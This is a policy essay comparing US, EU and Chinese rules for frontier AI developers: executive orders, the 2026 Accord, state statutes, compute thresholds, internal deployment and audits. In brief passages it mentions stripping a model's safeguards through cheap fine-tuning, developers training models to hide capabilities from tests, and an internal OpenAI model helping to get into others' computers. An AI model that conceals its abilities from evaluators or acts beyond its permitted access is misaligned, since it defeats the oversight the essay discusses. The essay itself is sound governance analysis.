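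The structure of Trump's order is less similar to the Biden requirement he had revoked than PPC Land claims. Biden's order compelled developers to send in reports, including the results of their own tests, but it didn't give officials the model. Under Trump's order, officials can learn more by testing the model themselves than they would from a company's summary, but only if the developer chooses to hand it over.

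### The framework nobody outside could read

Officials finished the framework by the deadline but didn't publish it. On 7 August the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people access to federal records. The group sued on 1 September. Eight days later, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked Trump to release the framework and argued that rules for reviewing frontier models should be public.

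The government replied on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One was a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Protect Democracy had also asked who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the framework had, but got no answer to either question. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

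The government cited three exemptions in the Act to withhold the framework itself. They protect classified information, information that another statute makes secret, and internal deliberations and legal advice. The first may well apply to parts of the framework, because a published list of hacking tests would help developers train a model to hide its abilities and might give attackers ideas. The exemption for deliberations is harder to justify for a finished framework, because American courts have long held that agencies can't use it to hide rules they apply. The government could also keep the tests secret while publishing the steps, the deadlines and the names of the officials who decide.

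### The argument that this is licensing without a statute

A licence in the ordinary sense has standard elements, as drug approval shows. A company applies for approval, officials judge the drug against published criteria, and selling it without approval is illegal. If officials refuse, the company can ask for reasons and go to court.

Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy, argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their models and which customers get them, without legislation authorizing it to do so. In its complaint, the group calls this a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Lawfare reached a similar view in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing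 System* (2026).

The argument depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* says that refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a developer's reputation, so taking part may be close to mandatory. By the end of June, there was some evidence for this. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that had seen this would be reluctant to decline an invitation from the NSA.

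The administration denies imposing any licensing requirement. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. King & Spalding quote a White House post that rejects model oversight as "government overreach" and says it would chill free speech and innovation. In September, Vice President JD Vance likewise praised working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

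The disclaimer only stops officials from using that section of the order as the basis for a licence. It leaves in place export controls and other powers, which the government used against Anthropic. But Allen's claim that the government chooses which companies can release their products goes further than the public evidence. Two interventions in one month show that officials can delay a release, not that every release needs approval. If a developer declined the review, released a covered model and faced no consequences, that would be good evidence for the administration's position.

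For democratic accountability, the missing safeguards matter more than what the arrangement is called. It may give officials more control over a frontier developer than Biden's order did, because they can test the model and have shown that they can take it off the market. But those officials are now less accountable to Congress and voters. Companies have no published criteria to meet, Congress has set no limits, and voters can't tell whether officials asked for too much or let a dangerous model through.

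### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order of the same day that makes "super intelligence" the administration's new name for AI in general. On safety, Trump asked for promises that day instead of using his formal powers.

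*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies promised. A developer should monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

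The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published those reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

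Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism to enforce it. Trump's explanation was that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to "get into". He is right about the difficulty, but outside auditors face it too, and the Accord depends on them. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The company picks the auditor and writes the standards that the auditor checks, and the report goes to the company's own board.

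The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) head the government's "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). In October it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force can ask questions, but the Accord gives it no right to an answer. The FTC can punish companies that deceive consumers, so it could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception. It would have to prove that the promise mattered to the people who bought the product, which isn't easy for a promise about a board committee.

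Some of the signatories see the Accord as a first step. Its text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks celebrated the companies for "accepting responsibility". Voluntary promises also have one advantage, speed. If the companies keep to the timetable, all six will have hired outside auditors by about three months after signing, whereas no American statute will require an audit of a frontier developer before 2028.

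### State statutes

That statute is from Illinois. Congress has failed to agree on a federal law, but three states have passed their own laws for frontier developers, and each went through an elected legislature and a governor.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

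From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and imposes similar duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028.

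These laws do more than the Accord to fill the gap left by the revocation. The Accord and the Illinois law both call for an outside auditor, but a company that skips the audit in Illinois breaks the law. A new governor can't revoke the statute, because the legislature would have to repeal it. The laws are also useful outside their own states, since anyone in Ohio or Nairobi can read a framework that California requires a company to publish.

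State laws have a different weakness because Congress can override them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states with laws identified as burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs judges or Congress to do it. The White House has asked Congress for a statute that would preempt state AI laws, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists as a proposal that hasn't been enacted.

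A federal statute could improve on three state ones by giving developers one set of duties and voters in all fifty states a say in them. But a federal statute that overrides the state laws and puts little in their place would leave frontier developers with fewer binding duties than they have now. Neither kind of statute is currently close to passing. Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse and that Trump opposes legislation. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI.

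### Two readings of the revocation

Many supporters of the 2023 order saw its end as a failure of accountability. Opponents could reasonably see it as an example of accountability, because Trump had campaigned on ending the order and it is hard to claim that voters control a rule they can't get rid of.

This reading is right about Trump's authority to revoke the order, but it doesn't help much with holding the companies accountable. Accountability means judging past conduct, so the rule must still be in force when that judgment is made. A developer that started training a model in 2024 might release it in 2025 and learn of a serious fault in 2026. Under the 2023 order, it would have had to report its plans, but the government had stopped requiring reports by the time anyone could see how those plans turned out. A company that expects this can submit reports with little detail and wait for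 the next election.

Revoking the executive order was legitimate, and the order was also a weak way to hold a company to account. Repealing the AI Act would take longer and involve more people, because it would require a public proposal and a vote, both of which the Act's defenders could contest. Elected politicians can still change the Act, as the AI Omnibus showed, but no single election winner could cancel it on the first day in office.

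The strongest argument for executive orders is that the alternative was probably no rule at all. Congress didn't pass a frontier AI law under Biden and hasn't passed one under Trump, so a president who waited for a statute would have collected no reports. A badly drafted law that is hard to repeal also stays in force for years while the technology changes. These are good reasons to start with an order, but they don't justify stopping there. Biden's administration had almost fifteen months to turn the reporting duty into a regulation and produced only a draft.

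## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Even a statute that no president can cancel doesn't bind a company outside its scope. The three governments bring developers under their rules at different points. The EU's rules mostly apply once a model reaches the market, the 2023 US order applied when a company trained a very large model, and China's rules apply when a company launches a service for the public. The difference matters most for models that a company trains but doesn't release.

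### The EU: general-purpose models and systemic risk

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act defines these models as able to perform a wide range of tasks competently, and its introduction adds that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. One exception is a model that only transcribes speech, which isn't general-purpose even if its training used 10^24 FLOP.

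The stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. These have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* (European Commission, consolidated text from July 2026) presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest this by showing that its model isn't among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission thinks a model with good safeguards still poses the risks those safeguards are meant to reduce.

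The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024), include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute and the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. So a very capable model trained with less compute can still be placed in the strict class, but only if someone at the Commission or on the panel notices it.

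An American or Chinese company that offers a model in the EU has the same duties as a European one such as Mistral, and must first appoint a representative there. It can avoid these duties by clearly ruling out any use of the model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. Developers that publish their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

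Many companies take an existing model and train it further. According to the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large.

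This rule protects small businesses from duties they could not meet, but the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed them from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Someone who did the same to a frontier model would use far less than a third of its training compute, so the duties would stay with the original developer, which might not know about the change.

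### The 2023 order: training runs and computing clusters

Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model by its size and the dangerous things it could do. But until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of genes and proteins, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, presumably because a fairly small specialised model could help someone design a pathogen. This lower threshold reached a different kind of company, such as EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that used about 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, a protein model announced in 2024. That is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

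The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Officials could therefore learn about a developer before it had trained a model.

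Foreign developers often rent American computers, so the US order tried to reach them through their suppliers. Robusto explains in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* that cloud companies would have had to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation for this in January 2024 but never finalised it.

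These duties applied whether or not the company planned to sell the model. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* names the compute reporting duty as the main reason to count the executive order as binding regulation.

### China: services for the public

The Interim Measures contain no compute threshold. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Companies, universities and other bodies that don't offer such services to the public there are exempt. Slaughter and May describe this as a concession to innovation that exempts both research and internal use. If a foreign company offers a service to the Chinese public and breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other authorities to take "technical measures", which can mean blocking the service.

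China's security assessment and filing requirements apply only to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A 2018 rule on internet services lists examples such as forums, chat groups and live streaming, and ends with a catch-all category. A general chatbot can discuss politics with millions of people at once, so its provider would struggle to argue that the rules don't cover it.

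A rule based on the audience is a poor way to identify frontier developers. A modest chatbot for the public may need a filing, while the most capable model in the country needs none as long as it isn't released to the public. The rule makes sense if the main worry is what people read. Developers also can't escape it by training more efficiently, as they could with a compute threshold.

Other Chinese rules partly fill this gap because they could cover some models before public launch. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, an ethics review system has applied since March 2026. An organisation's own ethics committee reviews most AI activities, though outside experts may have to review certain high-risk ones, such as highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings.

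### Three models worked through

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The model first multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter.

Take three invented models, all of them "dense", meaning that they use every parameter for every token:

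| Model | Calculation | Training compute | AI Act | 2023 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose, below the systemic-risk threshold | Below the threshold |
| B: 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Below the threshold |
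| C: 1 trillion parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (3 × 10^13) | 1.8 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Duty to report |

China's Interim Measures would treat all three models alike. If a company put Model A into a chatbot for the Chinese public, it would have to assess the service's security, file with the regulator and keep out illegal content. If the owner of Model C used it only in its own offices, the owner would have no duties under the Measures.

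A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they reach and the length of the run. Suppose a company trains Model C on 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and they reach 40% of that speed. The cluster then performs 2 × 10^19 operations per second, and training takes about 104 days. The cluster's theoretical maximum is 5 × 10^19 operations per second, so it wouldn't have counted as a large cluster under the 2023 order, even though it can train a model well above the order's threshold for models.

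The number of parameters alone can mislead. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. With 15.5 trillion training tokens, its training compute comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the figure for Model A.

Estimates near a threshold leave some room for judgement. The European Commission accepts any method as long as the developer believes the result is accurate within 30%, so a company could honestly report 8 × 10^24 when the true figure is just over the threshold.

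### What training compute leaves out

Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much compute their users run them with. A model can do better on a hard problem if it works on it for longer, or makes many attempts and picks the best. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so if Model A wrote a million tokens on each of a thousand attempts at one problem, it would use 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/45,000 of its training compute. None of this compute counts towards the EU threshold unless the developer uses the results for further training.

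Training methods also improve. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force, would take about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP two years later, well below the Act's threshold.

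Whether that is a gap depends on the threshold's purpose. The Act's strict class is defined relative to the most advanced models, so a model that only matches the best of 2024 probably shouldn't be in it in 2026. But a model that could help someone break into a hospital's network in 2024 can still do so in 2026, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, is the most awkward case. The Commission's guidelines count the computing used to produce that output, unless the output is publicly accessible, but not the computing used to train the large model. Suppose Model C generates 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and its owner trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them using another 3.6 × 10^23. The small model's total is about 4.4 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, although training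 Model C took forty times as much.

The guidelines might close part of this gap, because they treat whatever a developer builds from one large training run as the same model. They list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from the next, but they don't specify when a distilled model counts as a new one. The gap is fairly small if the owner also sells Model C, since the strict duties already cover the source of the small model's abilities. But if the owner sells only the small model, nothing it has on the market crosses the threshold.

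### Why regulators use a threshold anyway

Recital 111 of the Act calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Training compute hardly meets that standard any more, and the Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" in its guidelines. The Commission keeps it because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that a company can easily estimate.

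The better argument for a compute threshold is timing. A company must reserve chips and money before a large training run, so it knows in advance how much compute it will use. Tests of a model's abilities come later and are also imperfect, because the results depend on the tools and time the testers give the model. A compute threshold also leaves out thousands of small firms without anyone having to examine their models.

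A compute threshold is therefore a good way to decide which developers must report their models, but it can't reliably settle which models are dangerous. The AI Act more or less uses its threshold this way, since developers can contest the presumption it creates and regulators can designate models below it. Trump's June 2026 order relies instead on tests of cyber capabilities, which can identify an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss, but only if the developer submits it.

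Most developers don't publish their training compute, so it is hard to say exactly how many models are above each line in December 2026. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and estimated that only a few, including xAI's Grok 3, were above 10^26. Both numbers have almost certainly grown since. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. If complete, the list would let voters see which companies the strict duties cover, so they wouldn't have to rely on outsiders' estimates.

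### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use their best model internally before releasing it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Employees can use such a model to write software, run experiments or help train its successor, and the company may never release it. The model can still harm outsiders if someone steals the weights or if it gets into other people's computers, as an internal OpenAI research model helped to do in July 2026.

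The AI Act seems to leave out models that a company hasn't placed on the market. A company that places nothing on the market isn't a provider. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or enters service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the full article as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

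The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the main stage of training, which gives a model its general abilities. The guidelines base this view on two of the Act's recitals, which refer to measures along a model's entire lifecycle. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act's articles but can't override them.

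The Commission can also argue from the Act's articles. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. According to the guidelines, this can happen before training ends, and the developer should estimate the training compute before the main run starts. A duty to notify during training would make little sense if the Act had nothing to do with models in training.

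The two positions can be reconciled for a model that the company later sells in the EU. Article 2(8) does not regulate the research itself, but once the model is on the market, its provider must be able to show that it managed the risks from the beginning. A developer that plans to sell in Europe therefore has a good reason to comply early. A developer has much less reason to comply if its model never reaches the market, because it would never have to show how it managed the risks.

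Experts also disagree about what the AI Office can do before a model is released. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He pointed out that the Act is product legislation, centred on when a product reaches the market or enters service.

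### When internal use counts as placing on the market

Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to anything it supplies to others, as long as this doesn't affect people's rights. Conversely, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

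Some cases are easy under this test. A developer that uses an unreleased model to sort job applications in Dublin affects the applicants' rights. If the model answers customers' questions, it is probably essential to a service. A model that designs experiments for the next model is much harder to classify. The company could say that this is research and its customers receive nothing from it. A regulator could reply that the next model is the product, and the company couldn't have built it the same way without the internal one. The same reply would work against the owner of Model C, which sells only a distilled version.

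It is also legally risky to infer from Recital 97, which describes when the duties don't apply, that they apply in every other case. Under the articles, the duties still apply only if someone supplies the model commercially for distribution or use on the EU market. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers another route through the Act's coverage of AI systems, which combine a model with the software and permissions it needs to do things. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it for first use, including "for own use in the Union". Under another sentence of recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A bare model can't do much for a company's staff, so most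 internal use involves a system. On this reading, a developer that gives its employees in Paris an unreleased coding agent has placed the underlying model on the market.

The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research, but Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow. He compares it with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes research aimed at developing a product from scientific research, defined as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, but using a frontier model to speed up the training of its successor would be product development, so the Act would apply. Pistillo admits the analogy has limits, since some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

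This is the most careful argument for covering internal use, but its step from system to model depends on recital 97, which also exempts purely internal processes. Pistillo quotes the exemption in a footnote without resolving the conflict. A court could reconcile the two parts of the recital by ruling that building a model into a system normally counts as placing the model on the market, except when the use is purely internal. That would exempt many of the models he wants to cover.

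Geography may also put some models outside the Act. An American developer could keep an unreleased system away from its European staff and argue that it was not used in the EU. The Act does cover foreign companies whose systems produce output that someone uses in the EU, so sending the system's research results to a European office might be enough for the Act to apply. But a company that uses the system only in California and keeps the results there has a strong case that it doesn't. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope. That is sensible legal advice, but voters would still have to wait for a court to decide whether anyone had a duty to them.

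### Rules that start with training

This dispute did not arise under the 2023 order, because a company's reporting duty began when it was planning a training run. The owner of Model C would have had the same duty whether it sold the model, gave it away or kept it in-house.

The order gave officials information but no power to stop a training run or restrict internal use. Its threshold was also ten times higher than the EU's, so it would have missed Model B. But a regulator can't question a company about a model it doesn't know exists, so on this point a reporting duty that starts with training is clearly better than one that depends on a sale.

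The usual objection to covering unreleased models, that it would burden research, is a good argument for exempting small experiments. Scientists train many experimental models that come to nothing, and reviewing them all would waste their time and the regulator's. The objection is much weaker for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes months and which only a few companies can afford.

A legislature can cover internal use with a short provision, as California did in SB 53. The law uses the 10^26-operation threshold from Biden's executive order and, as Pistillo points out, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models. The EU could add a similar sentence to the AI Act, with a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary research.

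## Getting information from developers and checking it

Officials who supervise a frontier developer initially know much less about its models than the people who trained them. They can catch up by requiring the company to hand over documents and by testing the models themselves. Voters know even less than the officials. If only the state sees the documents, it can supervise the company, but the public can't judge the company or the officials responsible for supervising it.

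Some secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how a company guards its model weights would help thieves, but a summary of its test results carries much less risk.

### What the AI Act makes developers hand over

The duties depend on whether a model has systemic risk. Some of the deadlines below come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document from July 2025 that explains how providers can comply with the Act.

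| Information | Which models | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP | Systemic risk | Within two weeks | AI Office; the public gets a list of such models |
| Technical documentation | All general-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk | When an authority asks | AI Office and national authorities |
| Guide to the model's abilities and limits | Same as above | When another company builds on the model | That company |
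| Summary of training data | All general-purpose models | By release | Everyone |
| Safety and security framework | Systemic risk | Before release | AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
| Model report | Systemic risk | Normally before release | AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
| Serious-incident report | Systemic risk | Within 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

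Technical documentation covers the model's design and size, how the developer trained it and on what data, and how much computing and energy that took. For a model with systemic risk, it also covers the developer's tests and their results. The developer must write this documentation and keep it current, but authorities receive it only if they ask.

The Act itself requires developers to publish only one of these documents, the summary of training data. Slaughter and May explain that a developer must post it on its website and wherever else it distributes the model, no later than the day the model reaches the EU market. The Commission's template is a six-page form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its three parts: general facts about the provider and the model, a list of data sources, and the steps taken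 to respect copyright and remove illegal content. The sources include public and private datasets, scraped web pages, users' data and synthetic data generated by other AI models. For scraped pages, a large company must name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of material it took from them. It is allowed to disclose much less about data it has licensed.

The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A novelist can use the summary to find out whether a developer took material from a site that pirates books. It is of little use to someone worried about attacks on hospital networks, because it doesn't cover what the model can do. Under the Act, developers report the results of safety tests to officials rather than the public.

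### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how providers should evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, so the Code supplies it. According to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is relevant only to a few.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. *MÖVE* (2026), a comparison of language models for the German public sector, reports that Microsoft also signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and told the others to expect more requests for information.

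A signatory's main document is its safety and security framework, which describes how the company looks for dangers, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do when a model approaches that level. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists four risks that every framework must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

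The company then writes a report on each model. Suppose it has committed in its framework to restrict access to any model that can break into a well-defended network without help. The model report has to give the results of the hacking tests and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office normally receives the report before release, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days late. The company has to publish summaries of the framework and report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

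The framework must also set out who in the company is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities a company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. This partly addresses what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, because the AI Office can find out after a bad release whose job it was to object.

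Voters have no right to see the reports that companies make on serious incidents. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. A company has two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of the model's weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

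Europeans can nevertheless read most large developers' frameworks, mainly because the companies chose to publish them and because California's SB 53 now requires it. SB 53 does more than the AI Act to give the European public access to these frameworks.

### How the AI Office can check

To check a provider's documents, the AI Office can demand more of them, and it can fine a provider that refuses or misleads it. The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

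The Office can evaluate the model itself, or appoint outside experts to do so, if the documents aren't enough or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. Christoph explains that the Office can also demand access to the model through an API, which lets other software send requests to it, or by further technical means, including source code.

The kind of access testers have greatly affects what they can learn. Through an ordinary API they see only the model's answers, and they can learn little from a refusal about what the model could do without its safeguards. They can learn more from a version with the safeguards removed. If they have the weights, they can also retrain the model and examine its internal activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a proper audit as one that rests on "deep, secure access to non-public information" and that checks the company's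 practices and safety claims as well as its models.

The Act doesn't require a developer to hire such an auditor. The Code asks signatories to use independent evaluators, but a company can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The evaluators' job is to test the model, which is only part of an audit in this fuller sense.

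The Office has little capacity of its own. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers began. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's compute threshold a year earlier, so the unit had at most about one person per model. Not every model needs close attention, but thoroughly testing one model for dangerous abilities can take several specialists weeks.

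Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a policy think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That number covers all supervision, including reading documents, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure of 36, but it still suggests that the Office started with far fewer staff than it needs. Christoph also warned that the AI Omnibus would add to the Office's work by making it solely responsible for supervising AI systems that companies build on their own models. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

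The scientific panel adds expertise, but its members have other jobs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Its members met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026, at only the panel's second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel is most useful as a source of alerts, because an alert can lead to an evaluation that the Office hadn't planned.

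The Office may get information more easily from insiders than from any evaluation. Mätzler mentions that it has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. An employee who knows that a test went badly can tell the Office exactly which document to ask for. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), Hungary would go further and place EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

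### What the 2023 order collected

Biden's order required developers to report to the federal government on their training plans, the ownership and protection of model weights, and their safety tests. The public had no right to see any of these reports.

The safety tests were red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to behave harmfully. Until the government finished writing guidelines for these tests, a company had to report any test of whether its model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence events, or copy itself.

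Under the Commerce Department's proposal of September 2024, a company would have had to tell the department every quarter whether it planned a training run above 10^26 operations, or a large computing cluster, in the next six months. If it did, it would have had 30 days to answer a list of questions from the department. For almost two years after that, it would have had to report each quarter whether anything had changed. Robusto explains that Trump's freeze on new regulations stopped the proposal in January 2025, so the quarterly reports never began.

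The government did collect some information before then. In January 2024 the White House announced it had used the Defense Production Act to compel the developers of the most powerful systems to report, and the Commerce Department later referred to a pilot survey it had carried out that year. But the department never published the replies or a list of the companies that sent them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the developers answered fully or whether any official acted on the answers, so voters couldn't have judged the reporting duty by its results even if it had lasted.

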